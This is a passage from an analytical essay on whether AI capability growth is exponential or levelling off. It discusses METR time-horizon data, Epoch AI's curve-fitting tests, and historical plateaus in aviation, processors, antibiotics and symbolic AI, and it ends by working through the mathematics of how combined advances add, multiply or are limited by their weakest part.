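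The later values are much higher, but METR had changed its tasks in January 2026. According to METR, the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that would take a person at least eight hours grew from 14 to 31. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, though the models were the same.

Dividing Opus 4.6's 719 minutes by 1.55, to undo an increase as large as GPT-5's, still leaves about 460 minutes. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) gives 431 minutes when only the private tasks count. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the same model, so even the low end is 300 minutes. Opus 4.6 falls to the single S-curve's ceiling only if that low end is combined with the largest adjustment for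 the new tasks, and Mythos Preview later scored even higher, so the curve's ceiling was too low.

The two-part model hasn't failed in the same way. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, so the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview can't distinguish the two forecasts. If anything, both were too low. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, METR's long-run doubling time of seven months gives about 390 minutes by February 2026, which is little more than half of Opus 4.6's value, though inside its error range. A fair test of the two-part model needs measurements from after July 2026, but by then METR's tasks had become too easy to give reliable ones.

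The paper later became a position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its stated aim in the new abstract is still to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and the abstract calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The February version had already proposed a sensible test, to wait for new data and see which model had predicted it best.

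### Curves tested on unseen data

Forecasters can run a version of that test now by hiding the later part of the data they already have. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this with eight candidate curves. It fitted each curve to the results of early models, predicted the results of models released over the next six months, and recorded the error. It then added one more observation to the early group and repeated the process.

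Epoch used four measures. One was METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. The others were the Epoch Capabilities Index (a general score for AI models), an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from a coding test called WeirdML V2.

Progress had sped up since 2023 on every measure except WeirdML. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. METR's time horizon therefore grew faster than a single exponential. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

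A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained models for such conditions. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

Epoch did not include an S-curve among the eight candidates. Six could only run straight or bend upwards, but the other two allowed a change of slope and so could have shown a slowdown. The acceleration is therefore evidence that these measures were not slowing in early 2026, but it is much weaker evidence of how long they will keep rising. Ge, Bastani and Bastani would also expect rapid improvement after a new technique arrives, during the steep part of a second S-curve.

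Epoch AI adds that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Some measures bend however steadily the models improve. To build its mathematics index, Epoch modelled the chance that an AI answers a question correctly as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

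where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If θ rises at a constant rate, p follows the S-curve formula exactly, with a ceiling of 100%. For example, suppose that a test consists of equally hard questions and that a(θ − b) rises by 2 each year, starting from −2. The scores are 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The yearly gain falls from 38 percentage points to 10, although ability rises by the same amount every year. A mixture of easy and hard questions would stretch the curve, but it would still flatten near 100%.

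METR's time horizon has no such ceiling, but METR has to estimate it from success rates on a limited set of tasks, using a similar formula:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When β is about 0.6, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon, which roughly matches Opus 4.6.

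Such a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete half of a set of 16-hour tasks. If its horizon doubles to 32 hours, it should complete 60% of them. With only 31 long tasks, the standard error of a success rate is about nine percentage points, even if success on one task is independent of success on another. A doubling of the horizon would therefore be hard to distinguish from no progress.

None of METR's tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, and the best models fail too few of them for METR to put a firm upper bound on the length of task they can complete. People had timed only five of the 31 long tasks, and METR estimated the length of the others.

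Near this limit, better performance can produce a shorter horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to accommodate failures on easy tasks and became steeper. Other reasonable choices of curve reduced recent horizons by up to 35%. Such choices could make a bend appear in a chart or hide one.

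Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the suite lacks hard enough tasks only if the standard is 50% success, since models still don't reach 80% or 95% success on many of the tasks. He is right, and the 80% horizon should be able to reveal a plateau for longer than the 50% horizon can. But the two aren't fully independent. As the essay for METR explains, METR derives both from one curve with two adjustable constants, so better performance on hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon.

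### Measurements from late 2026

In a November 2026 update, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the update. The continued improvement counts against a plateau soon after July 2026, at least for work that software can check.

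The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Poor results on a new test don't show a plateau, because only repeated measurements could show whether models are improving at this kind of work.

Earlier that month, METR had estimated that progress inside Anthropic was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zvi grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the underlying rate, but he thinks the unreleased models point to a faster trend. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important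 evidence, so outsiders can't check much of the case for that trend.

Trends seem more reliable than individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons, however, could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility the paper did not test.

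Even an accurate doubling time doesn't show that each doubling is an equal improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between about two and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the leading models crossed most of this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of four minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had one of 40 minutes, so some of the speed in that period may come from the measure. That can't explain the rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours over the next 14 months.

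Lewis (2026) argues more generally, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Without such a scale, we can't say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. A curve that bends on one measure may be straight on another, even when both rank the models in the same order. Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by predicting something that matters in itself, such as how often AI completes a company's actual research tasks.

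In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 to estimate the length of internal tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. He puts it at only 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for flawed tasks and tools, and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are more than 30 times higher. The task length for OpenAI's models also grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted.

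This is good evidence that METR's tasks overstate what AI can do in ordinary research. It is weaker evidence of an approaching plateau, because slow growth doesn't show that progress is slowing, and four months is a short period. Researchers may also have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hold down the success rate.

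## Fields whose leading approach ran out

AI's record is too short to show what happens in the decades after a field's leading approach runs out, but some older fields have been through it. The OECD compared its stall scenario to passenger aircraft and its slowdown scenario to antibiotics. Processors and AI before 2012 are two more cases. In all four, progress levelled off on a measure people cared about. The cases differ in what caused the limit, whether and how soon a successor came, and what people in the field improved afterwards.

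### Passenger aircraft

The limit on propellers, Constant's "presumptive anomaly", hardly slowed aviation, because engineers had started working on a replacement early. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930. In April 1939 a German piston-engined aircraft set a speed record of 755 km/h, which no other piston aircraft officially beat for 30 years. The first jet flew that August, and by the end of 1945 a British jet had raised the record to 975 km/h.

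Airlines followed more slowly. The Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952 but suffered several fatal crashes, and jet travel became common only after Boeing's 707 entered service in 1958. The 707 cruised at roughly 500 knots (930 km/h), compared with about 180 knots for the Douglas DC-3 in 1936, an increase of 4.7% a year. At that rate, airliners in 2026 would fly at nearly 12,000 knots, more than three-quarters of the speed of a satellite in low orbit, but Boeing's 787 cruises at about 490 knots.

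Physics didn't forbid anything faster. Concorde carried passengers at about 1,150 knots from 1976 to 2003, but it was expensive to run. In level flight the engines' thrust equals the drag, and the drag equals the aircraft's weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. Therefore

fuel per kilometre = c·W / (V × L/D)

where W is the weight, V is the speed, L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio, and c is the fuel the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust.

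Concorde flew about 2.3 times as fast as a Boeing 747, which by itself would have saved fuel. But shock waves cut its lift-to-drag ratio to about 7, compared with 17 for the 747, and the two effects almost cancelled. Its engines also burned nearly twice as much fuel per hour for the same thrust, and it weighed about twice as much per seat at take-off. On these rough figures, it used about four times as much fuel per seat.

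In 1973, while Concorde was still being tested, oil prices jumped and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. The ban ruled out many of the best routes. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines, and no supersonic airliner has replaced them.

In the 1960s the British, French, Soviet and American governments all paid for supersonic airliner designs, and American officials expected airlines to buy hundreds. Boeing shaped the 747 so that airlines could easily convert it to carry freight once supersonic aircraft had taken its passengers. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for whatever came after the fastest military jets, but a similar prediction about airliners would have been hard to make at the time.

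Engineers improved fuel use instead. New airliners in 2014 burned about 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than those of 1968, a fall of about 1.3% a year. The early jets were much faster than the last big propeller airliners but burned more fuel. Fuel use then improved for half a century with no increase in speed.

### Processors

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 million steps per second in 1978 and its Pentium 4 at 3.8 billion in late 2004, an increase of 29% a year. Over the next 20 years the increase was about 2.5% a year, and by 2024 Intel's fastest desktop processor could reach 6.2 billion in short bursts.

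The limit was heat. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

P = C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of 1.4. Capacitance and voltage both fall by 1.4, and clock speed can rise by 1.4, so each transistor uses half the power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and the chip gets no hotter. For three decades chip makers could therefore have faster chips without paying for them in heat.

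By the mid-2000s chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage much, because a transistor that switches at a lower voltage leaks more current when it is off. The leakage grows about tenfold for each 60 to 100 millivolts taken off the switching threshold. If the voltage stays fixed while capacitance falls and frequency rises by the same factor, each transistor uses as much power as before. Since each generation fits twice as many transistors into the same area, the heat from each square millimetre then doubles.

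This limit was partly physical and partly economic. Enthusiasts who cool a processor with liquid helium have passed 9 billion steps per second, but such cooling is impractical for ordinary computers. Intel hadn't expected the problem. It had talked of reaching 10 billion by about 2011, but in 2004 it cancelled a Pentium 4 that would have run at 4 billion.

A successor was available almost at once. IBM had put two processors, or cores, on one server chip in 2001, and desktop chips with two cores went on sale in 2005. The difficulty moved to the software, which now had to divide its work between cores. If a fraction p of a program's work can be divided among n cores, the program speeds up by a factor of

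1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

When 90% of a program's work can be split among cores, 16 cores make the program 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. When 99.9% of the work can be split, 1,000 cores make it 500 times as fast.

Graphics chips have thousands of small cores, so they suit work that can be divided into parts and done at the same time. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and nearly all of that work can be divided this way. The end of rising clock speeds therefore affected AI researchers only a little, and much less than it affected people whose programs could not be divided.

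### Antibiotics

Most antibiotics started as chemicals that soil microbes produce. *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013) reports that nearly all antibiotics in use were discovered between the 1940s and the 1960s or derive from ones that were. Researchers found most of them by growing soil bacteria called actinomycetes and testing whether they killed other bacteria. The method kept finding the same antibiotics, until picking out a new class among the known compounds took too much work to be practical.

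A simple model shows why a search like this runs down. If a fraction f of strains makes a certain compound, the chance of having missed it after testing N strains is

(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN)

Suppose a laboratory has tested 100,000 strains. It will have found a compound made by one strain in 1,000 about 100 times, but the chance that it has found a compound made by one strain in a million is only about 10%. To raise that chance to 50%, it would have to test almost 600,000 more strains and recognise the common compound about 600 more times.

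The expected successor became possible in 1995, when scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium. Companies could now search a genome for genes that bacteria need, then look for chemicals that block the proteins those genes produce. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne et al., 2007) describes how GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) evaluated more than 300 genes this way. Over seven years, GSK ran 70 high-throughput screens, in which machines test a large collection of chemicals against a target.

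Vallance (2014) gives the results in a slide presentation. GSK's 70 screens produced five leads (compounds promising enough to develop further), a success rate of 7%. Pfizer ran 62 screens and found four. The industry's average success rate across all diseases was 80%, which would have given GSK 56 leads. GSK mainly tested chemicals against isolated enzymes, while Pfizer also tested them against whole bacteria. The two companies got almost the same result, so it is hard to blame bad luck or one company's choices.

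Vallance's explanation is that researchers had many good targets but few good leads. A chemical can block an enzyme in a test tube and still be useless as a drug because it can't get into the bacterium. Lewis names poor penetration as one of the main reasons the search failed. In *Antibacterial discovery*, subtitled "It's not about the target", Pompliano (2007) reports that genome sequencing had not yet put any novel antibacterial drug into the industry's pipeline. Genomics had made targets much easier to find, but the main difficulty was finding good leads.

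Many large companies also cut back their antibiotic research, because a course of antibiotics lasts days or weeks and so earns less than a drug that patients take for life. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the long gap was due to scientific difficulty and how much to a lack of effort.

Chemists kept improving the known classes, which was easier because they already knew which changes to a molecule helped. *Challenges in Novel Antibacterial Drug Discovery* (Silver, 2023) includes a timeline showing that researchers discovered almost every class empirically. Even apparently new drugs often had old origins. Fidaxomicin, approved in the United States in 2011, is a form of lipiarmycin, which scientists described in the 1970s.

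Antibiotics also differ from the other cases because they gradually stop working as microbes become resistant. Silver's slides show resistance rising over 30 years in several dangerous microbes. Without new antibiotics, doctors are left with fewer effective drugs, whereas airlines can still fly at 500 knots without faster aircraft.

Researchers may still find more antibiotics. In 2015 Lewis's group reported a new one, teixobactin, from a soil bacterium that earlier methods could not grow, so the soil had seemed exhausted partly because of what laboratories could cultivate. In March 2025, 30 years after the first bacterial genome was published, American regulators approved GSK's gepotidacin, which belongs to a new class.

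### Perceptrons

AI researchers have already lived through the exhaustion of a leading approach, and by some accounts they declared one exhausted too early. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988), in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, describe two rival programmes that began in the 1950s. Some researchers wanted computers to manipulate symbols by rules, as in logic. Others wanted to imitate the brain's ability to learn. The best-known product of the second group was Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network. In its simplest form it has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and it switches on when

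w1·x1 + w2·x2 > θ

where training adjusts the weights w1 and w2 and the threshold θ. Perhaps a hundred groups experimented with such machines.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that single-layer perceptrons can't do certain tasks. The smallest example is switching on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The perceptron must stay off when both inputs are 0, so the threshold θ can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so the weights w1 and w2 must each be greater than θ. Their sum is then greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the perceptron also switches on when both inputs are on. That is wrong, and no amount of training can fix it.

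Minsky and Papert proved this limit mathematically, but one small addition removes it. A unit h between the inputs and the output switches on only when both inputs are on, and the output switches on when x1 + x2 − 2h > 0.5. Their proofs did not cover networks with such middle layers. They wrote only that in their "intuitive judgment" the extension to these networks was sterile. Rosenblatt had already discussed networks with several layers and a way to train them.

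By 1970 only a few poorly funded groups still worked on neural networks. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that Minsky and Papert ran a symbolic AI laboratory, competed with the perceptron groups for money, and had been circulating drafts of their attack on perceptrons since about 1965. But symbolic programs also looked better at the time, because they could prove theorems using the same computers that perceptron researchers used, while perceptrons struggled to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones.

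The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the official account, in which *Perceptrons* showed that researchers had to abandon neural networks, arose from symbolic AI's growing institutional power. He also argues that people rewrote this account when neural networks came back. Papert's later essay *One AI or Many?* compares the standard history to a fairy tale in which he had been given a role. Effort on neural networks clearly fell after 1969, and the forecast may have been partly self-fulfilling, as with Christensen's disk drives.

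### Symbolic AI and the tree

Symbolic AI had a fast start. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from a logic textbook, and in 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) examined the results for the RAND Corporation in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He found that work on chess, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case begun with dramatic success and then suddenly run into difficulty. In 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but its quality was still nowhere near that of a human translator.

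Dreyfus thought these troubles had a common source. People notice what is relevant without checking everything else, tell essential features from accidental ones, and tolerate ambiguity. He did not believe anyone could reduce these abilities to explicit rules. He later added that common sense is largely know-how, like the ability to ride a bicycle, so a longer list of facts would not supply it.

Two AI researchers defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) reprints text from 1972 in which he offers two explanations for shrinking results. Researchers might be like someone approaching the speed of light, for whom each further gain in speed takes more energy. Or they might be up a tree, in which case more effort would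 be pointless and they would need "entirely different techniques".

This is the difference between falling returns and a ceiling below the goal. The comparison is memorable partly because everyone knows that trees are short. A researcher whose results are still improving doesn't know whether his approach has a ceiling below the goal, and he can't work that out from his progress alone. Dreyfus therefore needed a separate reason to think that explicit rules would never be enough, and he gave one.

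Some insiders had reached similar conclusions about particular programs. When Newell and George Ernst abandoned the General Problem Solver in 1967, they wrote that larger memories would relieve some of its troubles but that "conceptual difficulties would remain".

In Britain the main research funding body asked James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, for an independent opinion. In Lighthill, in *Artificial Intelligence*, he describes his report as the view of a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. Published in 1973, it found widespread disappointment and blamed much of it on the "combinatorial explosion". If a chess player has b possible moves in each position, looking d moves ahead means examining about N = b^d positions, so

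d = ln N / ln b

With b at about 35, a computer 1,000 times as fast can see fewer than two moves further, counting each player's moves separately.

The funding body published the report with a response by Stuart Sutherland and comments by three other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). One of the three, Donald Michie, led AI research at Edinburgh. McCarthy remarked in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. Britain nevertheless cut most of its support for AI research.

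Symbolic AI recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists such as doctors. These programs avoided the need for common sense by sticking to narrow subjects. The revival ended badly. Dreyfus reports in his 1992 edition that Japan closed its ten-year Fifth Generation project after conceding that it had made little impact on the world computer market. The US Department of Defense spent $500 million over five years on three goals, including a truck that could steer itself, and did not come close to any of them.

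### The return of neural networks

By then many researchers had switched to neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which showed what networks with middle layers could do when trained with an efficient method for adjusting all their weights. The book had 6,000 orders waiting on the day it went on sale. According to Dreyfus, almost all the Defense Department's AI funding was going to neural networks by 1992.

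The networks then disappointed people for another 20 years. They read handwritten digits on cheques, but most researchers came to prefer other statistical methods. Meanwhile, AI as a whole kept improving, notably in speech recognition, web search and chess.

The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a contest to recognise objects in photographs. They trained their network on 1.2 million labelled images using two graphics chips. It got about 15% of the test images wrong, compared with 26% for the best rival. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses.

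The neural network that succeeded in 2012 used a basic design and training method from the 1980s. The return of neural networks began 17 years after Minsky and Papert's book and took another 26 years to succeed. Researchers were waiting for data and enough computation as well as new ideas. Much of that computation came from the parallel chips that had become important after clock speeds stalled.

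### How far Dreyfus was right

Dreyfus was largely right about the approach. Nobody has produced human-level common sense by writing it down as facts and rules. Minsky predicted in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but in 1982 he called it one of the hardest science had ever undertaken. Dreyfus foresaw the difficulty in 1965, when hardly anyone in the field took him seriously. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his arguments as "a budget of fallacies".

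He was wrong about chess. He thought good play depended on a human sense of which moves deserved attention, and that a program without it would stay crude or get caught in a loop. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by searching about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. By Lighthill's formula, 36 billion positions are enough to look almost seven moves ahead. Skipping pointless lines of play, a standard technique, can at best double this to nearly 14.

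Each extra move of foresight in chess took far more computation than the last, but computers became so much faster that this stopped mattering. Simon's forecast came true 30 years late. Dreyfus had correctly noticed that people don't play chess by examining thousands of positions, but he mistakenly concluded that a machine couldn't win that way.

He also mistook a limit of the way people programmed digital computers for a limit of the computers themselves. In 1965 he wrote that everyday language and perception would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", modelled on the brain. But the programs that now translate and recognise speech run on digital computers. By 1992 he had accepted that a digital computer could simulate a neural network without following any rules about the world.

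Dreyfus's early conclusions about the field were more careful than his reputation suggests. He asked what could be done towards intelligent machines and answered, "Nothing directly." As *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"* describes, he recommended that people and computers work together, each doing what it did best. This was decent advice in chess, where for some years after 1997 a good player with a computer could beat a computer alone. He also noted that people did turn lead into gold some 300 years later, once they had given up alchemy and learned about the atomic nucleus. He was open to a successor approach but didn't claim to know when it would come.

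He was less careful about neural networks, although their arrival supported his case against rules. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart wrote that neural networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail". But they thought symbolic AI rested on the false assumption that every area of life has a theory, whereas they admitted that neural networks made no such assumption and might only be too hard to build.

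By 1992 this had become a dilemma for "all work in AI". A symbolic program would need an explicit account of everything people understand just by being human. A network would have to generalise as people do, and for that it might need a humanlike body, needs and emotions. His example of a network failing to generalise this way was one that the army had supposedly trained to spot tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. He called reinforcement learning a small step in the right direction but thought substantial progress towards brain-inspired AI was "highly unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

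His argument against networks was weaker than his argument against rules. He had given a reason why rules could not work, but his case against networks was mostly that existing ones failed and that nobody knew how the brain succeeded. That is a reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't establish a limit on what networks can do. He also noted that the brain has hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections, far more than any computer he could foresee. Some language models with about a trillion parameters, perhaps a hundredth of that number, now handle much of the ordinary language he thought difficult. Sutskever still makes a milder form of the complaint about generalisation, saying that models generalise far worse than people.

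Even so, the forecast looked good for two decades. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over." In 2012, the year neural networks finally succeeded, his *A History of First Step Fallacies* argued again that early success is no basis for predicting final success.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What levelled off | What the limit was | Successor | What improved afterwards |
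|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Passenger speed, near 500 knots from about 1960 | The cost of supersonic flight, plus noise | Jets became common on airliners 28 years after Whittle's patent application. Concorde followed the 707 by 18 years but failed commercially | Fuel use per seat |
| Processors | Clock speed, near 4 billion steps a second from 2004 | Heat, once voltage stopped falling | Multiple cores, on desktops within a year | Work done in parallel, especially on graphics chips |
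| Antibiotics | Discovery of new classes, after the 1960s | Repeated rediscovery of known compounds | Genomic screening, about 30 years later, which disappointed | Drugs within known classes |
| AI before 2012 | Symbolic programs' grasp of everyday situations, from the 1970s | Common sense could not be written down as rules | Neural networks, revived in 1986 and dominant after 2012 | Chess and speech, then images and language |

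Jets and multiple cores came in time, neural networks came late, and antibiotic discovery still has no successor that works as well as soil screening did. Counting the rows wouldn't tell us much about the odds for AI today, because the cases aren't a random sample.

We remember them because something striking happened. Suppose that a fraction p of all fields stall when their leading approach runs out, that people remember a stall with probability s, and that they remember a smooth handover with probability h. Among the remembered cases, the share of stalls is

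p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·h)

If only 10% of fields stall but people are nine times as likely to remember a field that stalled as one that didn't, half of the remembered cases will be stalls. Few people outside the industry know how many times hard disk makers have changed the type of head that reads the data.

People can also remember successes better than failures, as they do with computing, and a field that ended early may have no historians. We don't know which of the two effects is stronger, so we can't correct for them.

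The choice of measure adds to the problem. All four fields stalled if we judge aviation by passenger speed, processors by clock speed, antibiotics by new classes and symbolic AI by common sense. But fuel use per seat, computation per dollar, the supply of new drugs in known classes and strength at chess all kept improving, for decades at least, after the trouble began. Someone with a view about AI could choose either set of measures in good faith.

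The count also depends on when it is made. In 2007, when Dreyfus declared victory, neural networks looked like another failed successor, and AI would have been grouped with antibiotics. Five years later, AI would have started to look like a success. Antibiotics could move to the successes in the same way if drugs such as gepotidacin turn out to be the first of a series.

Four fields are too few to give a good estimate of how often fields stall, even if they had been chosen at random. If all four had stalled, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would still run from about 40% to 100%. A useful base rate would need a long list of fields, chosen before anyone knew how they turned out, with one measure fixed for each field and a deadline for the successor approach.

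A single case can refute a general claim, however it was chosen. Processors show that a field can keep advancing after its main measure of progress stops improving, and antibiotics show that a well-funded successor can fail even when the science behind it is sound.

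## Whether combining advances escapes diminishing returns

Processors kept improving after clock speed levelled off because designers could add cores instead. AI developers can also improve several things at once, including chips, training methods, data and the software around a model. People who expect progress to last often argue that such advances multiply, so the combined gain can keep growing after progress on each one has slowed, but this is true of only some combinations.

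### Three components under three rules

Suppose a system has three components, each of which starts at a value of 1 and can improve at most tenfold. If the advances add up, the system's value is the average of the components' values. If each advance makes the others more valuable, the system's value is the product of the three. If the system can't work better than its weakest component, its value is the lowest of the three. The system starts at 1 in every case.

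| How the components combine | One at 10, two still at 1 | All three at 10 | One stuck at 2, two at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add | 4 | 10 | 7.3 |
| They multiply | 10 | 1,000 | 200 |
| The weakest sets the total | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Once one component has reached its limit, a system whose components' contributions add up can improve only 2.5-fold more, from 4 to 10. If the contributions multiply, the system can still improve a hundredfold. If the weakest component sets the total, improving the first component has not raised the total yet, and improving just one of the others would not raise it either.

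In the last column, one component has a much lower ceiling than expected. This reduces the potential improvement by about a quarter if the components' gains add, and by four-fifths if they multiply or if the weakest component limits the system. But the system whose gains multiply still ends up 200 times better than it began, while the one limited by its weakest component ends up only 2 times better.

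Multiplying advances together makes the total gain larger, but it doesn't stop growth from slowing. If each of three components improves by 10% a year, their product improves by 33%. The rate drops to 21% when one component reaches its limit and to 10% when another does. Growth recovers only if the remaining components speed up or a new one appears.

Advances multiplied in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4.4% each, compounded. If each had instead added 4.4% of the original speed, training would have become less than five times as fast.

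There is also a milder version of the weakest-part rule. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. Overall efficiency A then follows

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

where A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes. If both cost the same at first, making one of them ten times as efficient makes the whole only 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a thousand times as efficient still doesn't quite double the total. The same arithmetic limits a program when processor cores can share only part of its work.

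Even when the contributions of several components multiply, the weakest can limit the result if the others have little room to improve. Suppose a job has three stages, and a model succeeds at them 90%, 90% and 20% of the time, so it finishes about 16% of jobs. Perfecting the two good stages would raise that to only 20%.

### A product of S-curves

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani prove a theorem about components that multiply when each one follows an S-curve. The model they fitted to METR's data had two components, but the theorem allows any number, k, with evenly spaced inflection points:

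f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is the standard S-curve with its ceiling and steepness both set to 1, and α is the gap between one inflection point and the next. The theorem requires α to be at least 2. If each component doubles every year at the start, the gap must be at least about three years.

The percentage growth rate of an S-curve falls as it approaches its ceiling, and when components multiply together, their growth rates add. If three components each double every year at first, their product doubles about every four months until the first one nears its inflection point. When one has levelled off, the product doubles every six months, and when two have, it doubles once a year. By the last inflection point, the product has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can grow at most fourfold from there.

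Between the first and last inflection points, the curve is roughly

f(x) ≈ e^(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

which is the rising side of a bell curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani describe this as exponential progress with a shrinking base. On a logarithmic chart it bends downwards the whole way. METR's time horizons have bent slightly upwards since 2023, so the theorem alone doesn't reproduce the recent record.

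The mismatch arises because every component in the theorem grows at full speed from the beginning, as though reasoning training had been improving language models for years before anyone invented it. The model for METR's data avoids this problem because its factor for reasoning stays near 1 until reasoning training starts to work. Such a factor grows in one burst and then levels off. If a new technique arrived every three years and each eventually made models ten times as capable, capability would grow by an average factor of 2.15 a year for as long as new techniques kept coming.

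A finite stock of techniques therefore has to end in a plateau, since every factor has a ceiling and so does their product. A continuing stream of techniques can also plateau if the gains shrink fast enough. Suppose successive techniques improve the whole by 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and so on. After n techniques the total is n + 1 times its starting value, so it grows without limit. If the gains are instead 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, the total never reaches five times its starting value. After three techniques the two totals are 4 and 3.75 times the starting value, so it would be hard to tell from the early record which pattern the gains were following.

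Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge that their result depends on multiplication, an assumption that still needs substantial work to validate. They also leave open whether another breakthrough as big as reasoning training will come, and say only knowledge of the field can answer that.

### Old ideas as ingredients for new ones

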